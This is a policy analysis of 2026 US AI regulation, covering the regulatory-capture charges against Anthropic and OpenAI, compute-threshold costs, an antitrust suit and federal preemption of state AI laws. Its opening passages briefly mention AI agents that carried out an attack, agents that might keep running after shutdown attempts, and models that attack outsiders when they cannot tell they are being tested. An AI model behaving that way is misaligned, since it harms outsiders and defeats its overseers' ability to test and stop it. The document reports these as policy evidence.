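Trump's version is in some tension with itself, because a technology powerful enough to give China lasting dominance also sounds powerful enough to do great harm. Trump could answer that AI is dangerous only in hostile hands. The July attack is evidence against that, but it doesn't show that agents acting on their own could do as much damage as a hostile state.

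Sanders also faces a problem, because a lasting ban would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, or controls strong enough to hold China back, his pause would at best gain time, and the United States would have less influence over how China used it.

### What would change minds

The administration would have good reason to take the danger more seriously if a comparable attack happened in an ordinary product with its usual safeguards on. Agents that kept operating after their developer tried to shut them down would be even stronger evidence, because the agents in the 2026 incidents did not show that ability. Full publication of METR's findings on Anthropic would also strengthen the case if the redacted material confirmed that AI is doubling the pace of its own development.

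Sanders would have less reason for an immediate pause if newer models almost never attacked outsiders in tests they could not recognize as tests. His case would also be weaker if models remained poor at judgment while their scores on checkable tasks kept rising, since a takeover would presumably require judgment. METR's independent investigation of the four Anthropic cases may help clarify motive. Anthropic has agreed to let its employees share confidential information with the investigators. None of this would address Sanders's objection that a few billionaires should not be making the decision.

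The most informative evidence about China would be whether Beijing lets outsiders verify anything. If it admitted inspectors to a large data center, or used the new channel to report an accident at a Chinese company, the claim that China will never slow down would look much weaker. If American intelligence agencies found a secret Chinese training run during a joint pause, or Chinese models caught up despite the chip controls, slowing down would be much harder to defend, even for people who share Sanders's fears.

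## Whether safety rules would entrench the largest AI companies

Someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous enough to slow down may still distrust the companies that ask Congress to regulate them. If Anthropic and OpenAI want safety rules, those rules may serve the companies' own interests. David Sacks makes this charge of regulatory capture, as do progressives who disagree with the Trump administration on nearly everything else.

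### How an industry can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A government can give companies things they cannot easily get on their own, such as subsidies, fixed prices and protection from new competitors. Each company gains a lot from such rules and each customer loses only a little, so the companies lobby hard while most customers never notice.

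One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline. The conservative commentator Erick Erickson uses the same example against Anthropic in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), noting that in 40 years the board never approved a new major carrier.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules can be popular. Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased both Baptists, who argued for them on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who made money selling alcohol illegally when they had no legal competition. Yandle later applied the idea in Reason to Sam Altman's call for AI licensing, which he compared to the printing rights that Elizabeth I gave to a member of a printing guild.

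Nobody in Yandle's story has to be lying. The Baptists may be right about drink, and a law that enriches bootleggers may still reduce drinking. Similarly, even if Anthropic would profit from a safety law, the law could still make people safer.

Regulation is most likely to help established companies under these conditions:

- Complying costs a small company about as much as a large one.
- A newcomer needs permission to enter the market.
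- Officials depend on the industry for expertise, staff or evidence.
- A company that follows the rules gains protection from lawsuits.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence on the first condition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology vendors in the week after the law took effect in 2018. The market for those vendors became 17 percent more concentrated. But the GDPR covers companies of almost every size, whereas most AI safety bills exempt small developers from their most expensive duties.

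### Too strict for start-ups, or too weak for everyone

Sacks thinks the big laboratories want strict rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. He calls the industry a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 凤凰网. In July he accused Anthropic of trying to discredit Chinese open models that American start-ups build on. He said the coding company Cursor, for example, had used Kimi K2.5. ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition".

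In September, Sacks also suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*), though Coxon gave up his shares in the company when he left.

Critics on the left complain that the AI laboratories want weak rules that they can write themselves. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, treats the executives' apocalyptic talk as misdirection and complains that they present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger someone else should prevent. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said that OpenAI had asked for rules on models above some threshold, "thus excluding everything that they already have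 out in commercial use" (AI Now Institute's *what normal americans not ai companies want for ai*).

West objects that the thresholds are too high. Lowering them would extend the rules to more of the start-ups that Sacks wants to protect, and he already considers the thresholds too low.

Both complaints could still be true of the same law. Suppose Congress required every developer to keep a safety team and hire an approved auditor, and leading companies such as Anthropic already had both. The law would change almost nothing for them, but a start-up that had neither would have to pay for both. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* makes roughly this argument about mandatory audits, calling them "a textbook regulatory moat" and saying that Anthropic already has the structure to comply.

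Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) about how regulatory capture might happen in the United States. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities, which is closer to the left's complaint than to Sacks's. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, meaning that companies shape which problems officials discuss. The study records what experts feared in 2024, before most of the current bills existed, and doesn't measure how much influence companies had.

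### What it costs to reach the threshold

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. The leading models use about 10²⁷, or 100 times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The day after the draft leaked, Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

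The cost of crossing the threshold depends on the chips' speed and price. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training in 2023 and 2024, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, after allowing for delays in receiving data.

1. Dividing 10²⁵ by 4 × 10¹⁴ gives 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work for one chip.
2. That is about 7 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in 29 days.
3. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to about $14 million.

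Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast and costs more to rent. The figures below assume a rental price of $4 an hour and the same 40 percent efficiency. The last row assumes the developer trains with less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Cost of 10²⁵ | Cost of 10²⁶ | Cost of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2 an hour | 4 × 10¹⁴ | $14 million | $139 million | $1.4 billion |
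| B200 at $4 an hour, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | $12 million | $123 million | $1.2 billion |
| B200 at $4 an hour, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | $6 million | $62 million | $620 million |

These sums cover only the final training run. Staff, data and failed experiments can cost more than the run. Even so, a well-funded start-up could afford to train a model above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the price will probably fall. If the price of computation halved every two years, a run that costs $12 million now would cost $3 million in four years.

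Compliance costs matter more for smaller training runs. If audits and paperwork cost $3 million regardless of a run's size, they would add 25 percent to the cost of a $12 million run and 0.25 percent to that of a $1.2 billion run.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, at least for now, because most start-ups do not train large models from scratch. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Many more companies adapt someone else's model, so how many companies the law covers depends largely on whether it counts the original developer's computation as theirs.

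Training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, according to a common rule of thumb. The rule multiplies six operations by the number of parameters (the numbers inside a model) that are active at a time, here about 32 billion, and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training, here about 30 trillion. If the law counted this training, a start-up that built on the model would cross a threshold of 10²⁵ operations by adding about 70 percent as much training of its own. If the law counted only the start-up's own training, few companies that adapt models would come close to the threshold.

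#### Adding a revenue test

Legislators can keep a low compute threshold and still spare start-ups by adding a test of revenue. The table applies four possible rules to three invented companies and to Larkspur, the example from the FRONTIER Act:

| Developer | 10²⁵ alone | 10²⁵ and $500 million in yearly revenue | 10²⁶ alone | 10²⁶ and $500 million in yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁵ operations, $20 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
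| Software firm: 2 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Exempt | Exempt |
| Larkspur at first: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 million | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Exempt |
| Leading laboratory: 10²⁷ operations, $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

A revenue test answers much of Sacks's objection, but it exempts Larkspur, whose model is ten times the size of the start-up's and might be dangerous before it earns anything. A spending test would cover Larkspur. California's vetoed SB 1047 included one, applying to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. But a spending test can stop covering training runs of the same size as they become cheaper. On the figures above, a 10²⁶ run that cost $139 million on H100s costs $62 million on B200s with 8-bit arithmetic, which is below SB 1047's threshold.

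Sacks's objection is strongest against Sanders and Casar's bill, whose pause also starts at 10²⁵ operations. It is much weaker against the FRONTIER Act and the three state laws, which start at 10²⁶ operations and apply most of their duties only to bigger companies. Erickson goes further than Sacks and warns that if Congress ties federal approval to model size, Anthropic will clear the threshold and start-ups will not. But if the rule applies only above a certain model size, a company whose models are smaller needs no approval.

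Start-ups dispute that revenue tests protect them, according to Lawfare. One possible reason is that a company loses its exemption as it grows. If it hopes to reach $500 million in revenue, it and its investors have to plan for the rules that apply at that level.

### What the companies lobbied for

The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied for different things. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House in 2025 to override state AI laws. It did not ask Congress for "foundational" safety legislation until September 2026. Anthropic has supported regulation for longer, though it has sometimes weakened bills.

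Amodei described some of this work in a long post covered by 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026) on December 8. He said the large AI companies hated SB 1047 and it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them was neutral. He therefore drafted several alternative designs for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor. After SB 53 became law, Anthropic pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and Amodei believes the company played a key role in passing the Illinois law. Critics online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law.

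Both camps can cite the SB 1047 episode. The amendments Anthropic sought removed a planned state agency and limited California's power to sue a company before any harm had occurred, which looks like a company weakening its own regulation. But Anthropic's rivals wanted no bill at all, so Amodei can also say he was trying to save SB 1047.

Anthropic has since publicly called for much tougher rules. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed measures including mandatory tests for dangers from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. By November he was also asking for limits on the speed of AI development.

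The leaked draft did not fit that trend. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said it translated the company's existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for. A weak draft can become the starting point for negotiations even if its author would accept something stronger. Amodei said he had never read the draft because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law, and he took responsibility for its overly broad language on state laws. His explanation may be true, but it is awkward because legislators could reasonably have assumed that a text from Anthropic reflected its chief executive's views.

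It is too early to tell whether SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has discouraged new developers, so the available evidence is more about motives than effects.

### Campaign money on both sides

The super PAC Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Alex Bores. It had a budget of about $100 million when it named him its first target in November 2025. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reported that the attack initially helped Bores by making him better known. The group's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, portrayed him as a tool of effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

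In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that Brad Carson helps lead and that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Amodei later described this kind of spending as a counterweight to Leading the Future, which opposes regulation. By these figures, Leading the Future started with about five times as much as Anthropic gave.

OpenAI's president has funded opponents of strict safety rules. This counts against the simplest form of Sacks's theory, that such rules clearly benefit large developers, because one would then expect the leading developers to fund support for them together. However, a rule could still help Anthropic and hurt OpenAI.

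Stigler's theory also applies to the people who oppose regulation, because an industry can benefit from blocking rules as well as from writing them. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups and Sacks is a venture capitalist, so both belong to an industry that gains when young companies have fewer obligations. Delaying rules also helps the industry, because AI companies will have more money to spend on elections once they have grown.

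### The antitrust suit

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1960s, rival companies may jointly lobby for a law that would hurt their competitors, but competition law still forbids them to agree among themselves to offer customers less. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore campaign together for a law limiting how fast companies develop AI, but they might break the law if they agreed on a limit privately.

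Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

On September 18, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. The theory of harm is that competing companies have to keep improving their products, but if they slowed down together, they could postpone expensive training runs while still collecting subscriptions.

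Proving an agreement will be harder. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must present facts suggesting an actual agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. In the September essay, Anthropic committed only to admitting outside evaluators. Altman and Musk publicly endorsed the general idea, but an endorsement is not a promise to each other to train more slowly.

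Constantin reported that Sacks told the companies to stop claiming they needed a waiver "so you can form a cartel". But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". If he meant an agreement between the companies, he was recommending the kind of deal the subscribers are suing over.

Some progressives distrust the waiver as much as Sacks does. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they accept that companies might hold safety talks under the right structure. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already seek such guidance from the Justice Department by describing a plan and asking whether the department would challenge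 it in court.

A slowdown among the leading AI companies would work poorly as a cartel if their competitors were not restrained, because those competitors would catch up and take their customers. The slowdown would be much more profitable for the leaders if the law also slowed everyone behind them, so which companies the law covers matters a great deal.

### Anthropic's reply

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August, in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. He said Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and help their smaller competitors. His examples were revenue exemptions, tougher tests for the most capable models and a limit on pace that would apply only to the leaders. He also rejected the idea that regulation always concentrates power. He compared fair institutions to courts, which he said can seem elitist but protect vulnerable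 people better than a mob would.

Amodei overstated the exemption in SB 53 when he said the law completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must still publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. His main point holds, because the most demanding duties fall on large developers.

A speed limit that only ever applied to the leading AI companies would let smaller competitors catch up, and one of them could soon build the model that the leaders had agreed to delay. The best open models are only months behind the leading ones in hacking ability. To keep working, the limit would eventually have to cover the challengers too, and it would then start to protect the leaders. A sincere safety advocate and a would-be monopolist might both support that extension.

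### Telling sincere support from self-interest

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz, who wants stricter rules than Anthropic does, credits the company with some such sacrifices but judges that its draft bill was not clearly better than no federal law. A company can ask for regulation out of good or bad motives, so the specific rules it asks for are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation.

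A company's position on liability is one of the better tests of whether it supports safety rules only to protect itself. Erickson pointed out that Amodei's September essay did not mention liability, and argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb, while liability grows with the harm its products do. Two months later Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability and that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A company that wanted only protection would not have volunteered that position. But he wanted companies to pay only when they failed to take reasonable care, which is cheaper for them than strict liability.

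Critics also object to the choice of evaluators. Sacks says that METR, the group Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds that two early investors in Anthropic, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. Erickson says that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of his column, so its details need checking, but the conflict of interest is a fair concern. METR was open about Anthropic's redactions to its October assessment, which counts in favor of its independence. Anthropic could settle more of the doubt by backing evaluators assigned by the government, as the revised FRONTIER Act proposes. In his August post, Amodei leaned toward more industry control by supporting Demis Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, the organization that brokerage firms fund to police American stockbrokers.

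The strongest evidence of Anthropic's motives would come from its lobbying on a bill that was about to pass. If Anthropic kept lobbying for government-assigned evaluators and a speed limit after its rivals had won an exemption from them, self-interest would be a poor explanation. If it dropped those provisions in negotiations but kept the override of state laws, the critics on the left would have been right about it. Sacks's theory would gain support if Anthropic fought to keep a 10²⁵ threshold without a revenue test, because that rule would mainly burden companies far from the frontier.

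## Whether federal law should override state AI laws

The alliance between left and right has had its clearest effect on preemption. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and progressives and conservatives helped defeat both attempts. The debate has since moved from whether Congress should override state laws to which ones it should override and for how long.

### The case for one national rule

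AI companies usually release one model nationwide and can't easily train a separate version for each state. A strict California rule may therefore apply in practice in Ohio, whose voters don't elect California's legislators. Supporters of preemption also fear that state rules will conflict. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

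Small developers have the best claim to relief from state AI laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, objects that start-ups and open-source developers have to comply along with the largest laboratories. A second or third law of this kind will burden a company with ten employees much more than it will burden Google.

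Another argument is that the federal government is better equipped than the states to regulate AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare, general safety framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write detailed rules, but the department may struggle to supervise software companies on the other side of the country. The federal Commerce Department, by contrast, has decades of experience with complex rules. Bullock thinks Washington should start building AI expertise now, because it can't do so in a few months once a crisis begins.

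His example of a bad improvisation is the administration's use of export controls on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. No law designed for frontier AI guided that decision or entitled the company to a hearing.

This is a good argument for a federal law but a weaker one for removing state laws, since Congress could build up the Commerce Department and leave Illinois law in place.

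### The case for letting states act

The states' strongest argument is that California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not. Bullock also found that some of the disclosure rules in the June draft of the federal Great American AI Act came almost word for word from California's SB 53. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) told Roll Call that the draft would turn the present floor for state legislation "into a federal ceiling".

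States can also correct their own mistakes. Businesses found Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination onerous, and the state later replaced it with a milder one. Virginia considered licensing private verifiers of AI models, then decided to study the idea first, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Congress would find either change harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. If it overrides state laws with a flawed federal rule, the mistake could last for years.

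The three state laws on frontier safety also impose similar duties, so they differ less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Their deadlines for reporting an incident vary, but a company can satisfy them all by meeting the shortest. The complaint about conflicting rules is stronger for the many other AI laws, on subjects such as training data and automated hiring.

Bullock cares less about existing state laws than about the ones states might pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable and their risks perhaps harder to deny. A federal bill that blocked those laws could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026.

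### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

The first attempt to override state AI laws offered almost no federal rules to replace them. The House's version of the 2025 budget bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, with some exceptions, mainly for laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

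A budget bill can avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement only if its provisions concern federal money. Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. States would have to leave AI unregulated to get a share of $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure. In May, 40 state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress to oppose the moratorium, and in June, 17 Republican governors also opposed it in a letter to Senate leaders.

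Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the ten years to five and made exceptions for subjects such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, a concern for Nashville's musicians. But a state law on those subjects would lose its exception if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups objected that a company could use those words against almost any law. Steve Bannon and his allies also lobbied against the compromise, and Blackburn abandoned it within about a day.

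She and Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate adopted it early on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis against. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium voted for the amendment once they knew they had lost.

Some of those who voted to remove the ban on state AI laws did not object to preemption itself. Blackburn opposed the ban because Congress had not yet passed protections to replace those laws, and she later wrote her own bill for a national AI framework.

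### The attempt on the defense bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. A member who disliked the AI clause would have had to vote against military pay and equipment to stop it. Trump supported the plan in a post on November 18, which called for one federal standard and suggested putting it in either the defense bill or a separate bill.

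The summer's opponents objected again. Ron DeSantis, Josh Hawley and Marjorie Taylor Greene did so publicly, and 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress. Democrats whose votes the defense bill needed also opposed preemption. In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defense bill was not the best place for preemption and said leaders would look for another. The clause never reached a vote, so there is no roll call to compare with the earlier 99 to 1 vote.

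### The order of December 11

Trump turned to his own powers a few days later. His executive order of December 11, 2025, used several kinds of pressure:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States with such laws could lose some of the money left over from a $42 billion federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
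- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that makes an AI model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The order also directed White House advisers to recommend that Congress pass a law to override state AI laws. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) presents the June draft as a response to that instruction.

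The order made exceptions for subjects on which conservative critics had been loudest. It said the law it recommended to Congress should not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or a state government's own purchase and use of AI. But these exceptions applied only to that recommendation, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

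#### Why the order cannot override a state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A president's instructions to his own officials cannot do so on their own. A federal agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power over the subject. Congress also controls federal spending, so an agency that adds a grant condition Congress never authorized is likely to lose in court.

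Two Supreme Court cases about California laws on pigs show how much depends on Congress. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Court struck down parts of a law on the treatment of pigs that could no longer walk, including a ban on selling their meat, because a federal statute expressly barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) concerned a ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. No federal statute barred that law, and the Court rejected the argument that it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. The task force's main constitutional theory resembles that rejected argument.

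The early lawsuits gave the administration little help on this question. In March 2026, a federal judge in California refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI challenged it on trade-secret and free-speech grounds rather than preemption. In April, the Justice Department joined another xAI lawsuit, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and argued that the law violated equal protection. Colorado has since replaced the law, which removed much of the reason for that suit. The pressure may therefore have worked without a favorable court ruling, and a state that depends on federal broadband money has to take even a doubtful threat seriously.

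### Three versions of one clause

#### June: model development

The June draft would have blocked any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. It would have exempted general laws, common-law lawsuits and rules on how companies deploy or use AI. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and preempt AB 2013 and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

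The dispute was over which other state laws the draft would override. Bullock explains that courts could read "specifically regulating" in two ways. They might ask only whether a state law names AI development as its subject. He thinks they would more likely ask what the law does in practice, as the Supreme Court did in 2012 when it treated a ban on selling meat as a regulation of how slaughterhouses operate. The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release. Under the second reading, a state chatbot rule that a company could obey only by retraining its model would count as regulating development.

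Bullock expected a federal override to void part of Texas's AI law, including its ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He also listed Colorado's replacement law and some California privacy regulations among the rules it would void, and thought it might void chatbot laws like Idaho's. He would have accepted federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents if they replaced only state rules on the same subjects.

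#### July: three subjects

The July bill comes close to that trade. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their power over companies that only deploy or use AI. They could also still protect minors and set rules for their own use of AI, two of the exceptions in Trump's order.

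AB 2013 would probably survive the narrower clause, because it concerns training data rather than catastrophic risk. Start-ups would then lose the relief the June draft offered them, while the largest laboratories would still be free of the three frontier laws.

The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it means obligations that states create after the federal law takes effect, the existing California, New York and Illinois laws would survive. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause as a bar on passing new state laws. But the sponsors' summary, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says the clause is aimed at those three existing laws, so "new" might instead mean anything beyond what the federal law requires. A court would have to choose between these readings unless Congress clarified the wording.

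ARI also objected that preemption would start immediately, although the market for federal verifiers might take years to develop, and that the preemption clause no longer had its three-year limit. It warned that courts might apply the clause to state laws that protect patients and consumers from ordinary AI failures. The text gives this concern some support. It ties disclosure and audits to catastrophic risk, but its section on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and mentions stolen weights and loss of control only as examples. If a state required developers to report cases in which a medical model gave dangerous advice, a company could argue that federal law overrode the requirement. The state could reply that the section's heading refers to frontier AI.

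#### November: a floor

Trahan's November revision would make the federal rules a floor, so states could keep or pass stricter ones. The summary reported by Targeted News Service does not give the exact wording, and that wording matters, as "specifically regulating" and "new" show. Applying a floor also requires a test of which rule is stricter, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but allow less qualified auditors.

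### What would happen to the Illinois audit

SB 315 in Illinois is the only one of the three state laws that requires independent audits. Suppose Larkspur, the invented frontier developer, now has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which makes it a large developer under the state laws. Whether Illinois could make it undergo an audit depends on the version:

| Version | Could Illinois enforce its audit rule? | Federal check on Larkspur |
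|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | No, for ten years | None |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Yes, unless a court struck the rule down | None |
| June 2026 draft | No, for three years | A licensed verifier within a year, then every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably not, with no end date | A yearly audit; a licensed verifier only if Larkspur became very large |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Yes | Federal rules apply as well |

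Bullock thinks the federal rule could be better than the Illinois one, in which case losing the Illinois rule might not matter much. SB 315 requires a competent auditor and audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't expressly empower any agency to define those terms for AI models. Larkspur would also choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The June draft would have let a federal body license verifiers and set minimum standards for their work.

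But under the June draft, Larkspur could have gone a year without an outside check, state or federal, while the federal system was being set up. The draft would also have ended the federal AI center's authority after three years, according to Roll Call. Illinois could have started enforcing its rule again just as the center lost its powers, including its power to license verifiers.

The gap in the July bill is smaller for yearly audits, which an ordinary auditor can do, than for verification, which requires licensed organizations. Both depend on the Commerce Department. Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical about AI safety. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

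A company could also escape both state and federal audits. The July bill requires a yearly audit only of developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months. A hypothetical rival to Larkspur might train a frontier model, earn $600 million in a year and spend $900 million on AI over the 36 months. Illinois would require an audit of this company but probably could not enforce the requirement, because the bill's preemption clause protects every AI developer, including those exempt from the federal audit. Congress could close this gap by preempting state rules only for companies that the federal rule covers.

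Under the July bill, Illinois's attorney general could help enforce the federal rules. For verification, though, the state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations. Trahan's office had compared this kind of joint enforcement to the Clean Air Act. The comparison is a little generous, because that act lets states set stricter limits than the federal ones for factories and power plants, while the June and July texts would not let states set stricter rules for AI audits.

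Under the November revision, Larkspur would have to satisfy both the federal government and Illinois. One audit might satisfy both if the auditor met both sets of requirements. Even if federal law set only a minimum standard, a court could set aside the Illinois rule if Larkspur could not obey it without breaking federal law.

### Who changed the clause

The populists were most effective at stopping bills. In 2025 they helped make preemption too politically risky for Republicans who otherwise had little interest in AI. The attorneys general and governors showed that the objection extended beyond Trump's opponents. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, was still calling federal preemption a non-starter in June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

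Policy groups had more influence on the revisions made between June and July. *ICYMI*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, credits Public Knowledge. Trahan's office has a reason to flatter a new supporter, but the change does match the group's complaint about the June draft, as well as what Bullock wanted. ARI had also been putting pressure on Trahan at home, with advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

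It is less clear who removed the three-year limit. In June, Trahan's office defended the limit as a way to make Congress return to the subject. The sponsors' July summary gives no reason for dropping it. One plausible explanation is that supporters of preemption accepted a narrower clause in exchange for making it permanent.

The November floor addresses both of ARI's main complaints, about timing and permanence. It also goes further than the delay in preemption that the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute had asked for in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. These groups probably influenced the revision, though the midterms had also just strengthened the Democrats, many of whom never wanted preemption.

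### What the White House and House leaders want

The administration has not accepted a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. In its March 2026 legislative framework, it asked Congress to preempt state laws that place undue burdens on AI. The framework would bar states from regulating AI development at all, because the administration says development crosses state lines and affects national security. States also could not penalize a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They could still enforce general laws, protect children and decide where data centers go.

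The White House framework's preemption proposal is close to the June draft's preemption clause without the three-year limit. The White House also opposes creating any new federal body to write AI rules, which is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary. It therefore wants more preemption than the July bill offers, and less federal regulation in return.

House Republican leaders, who control which bills reach the floor, have sought preemption since 2025. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the full House by mid-September 2026. The FRONTIER Act faces an extra hurdle because the House referred it to the Science Committee as well as to Energy and Commerce.

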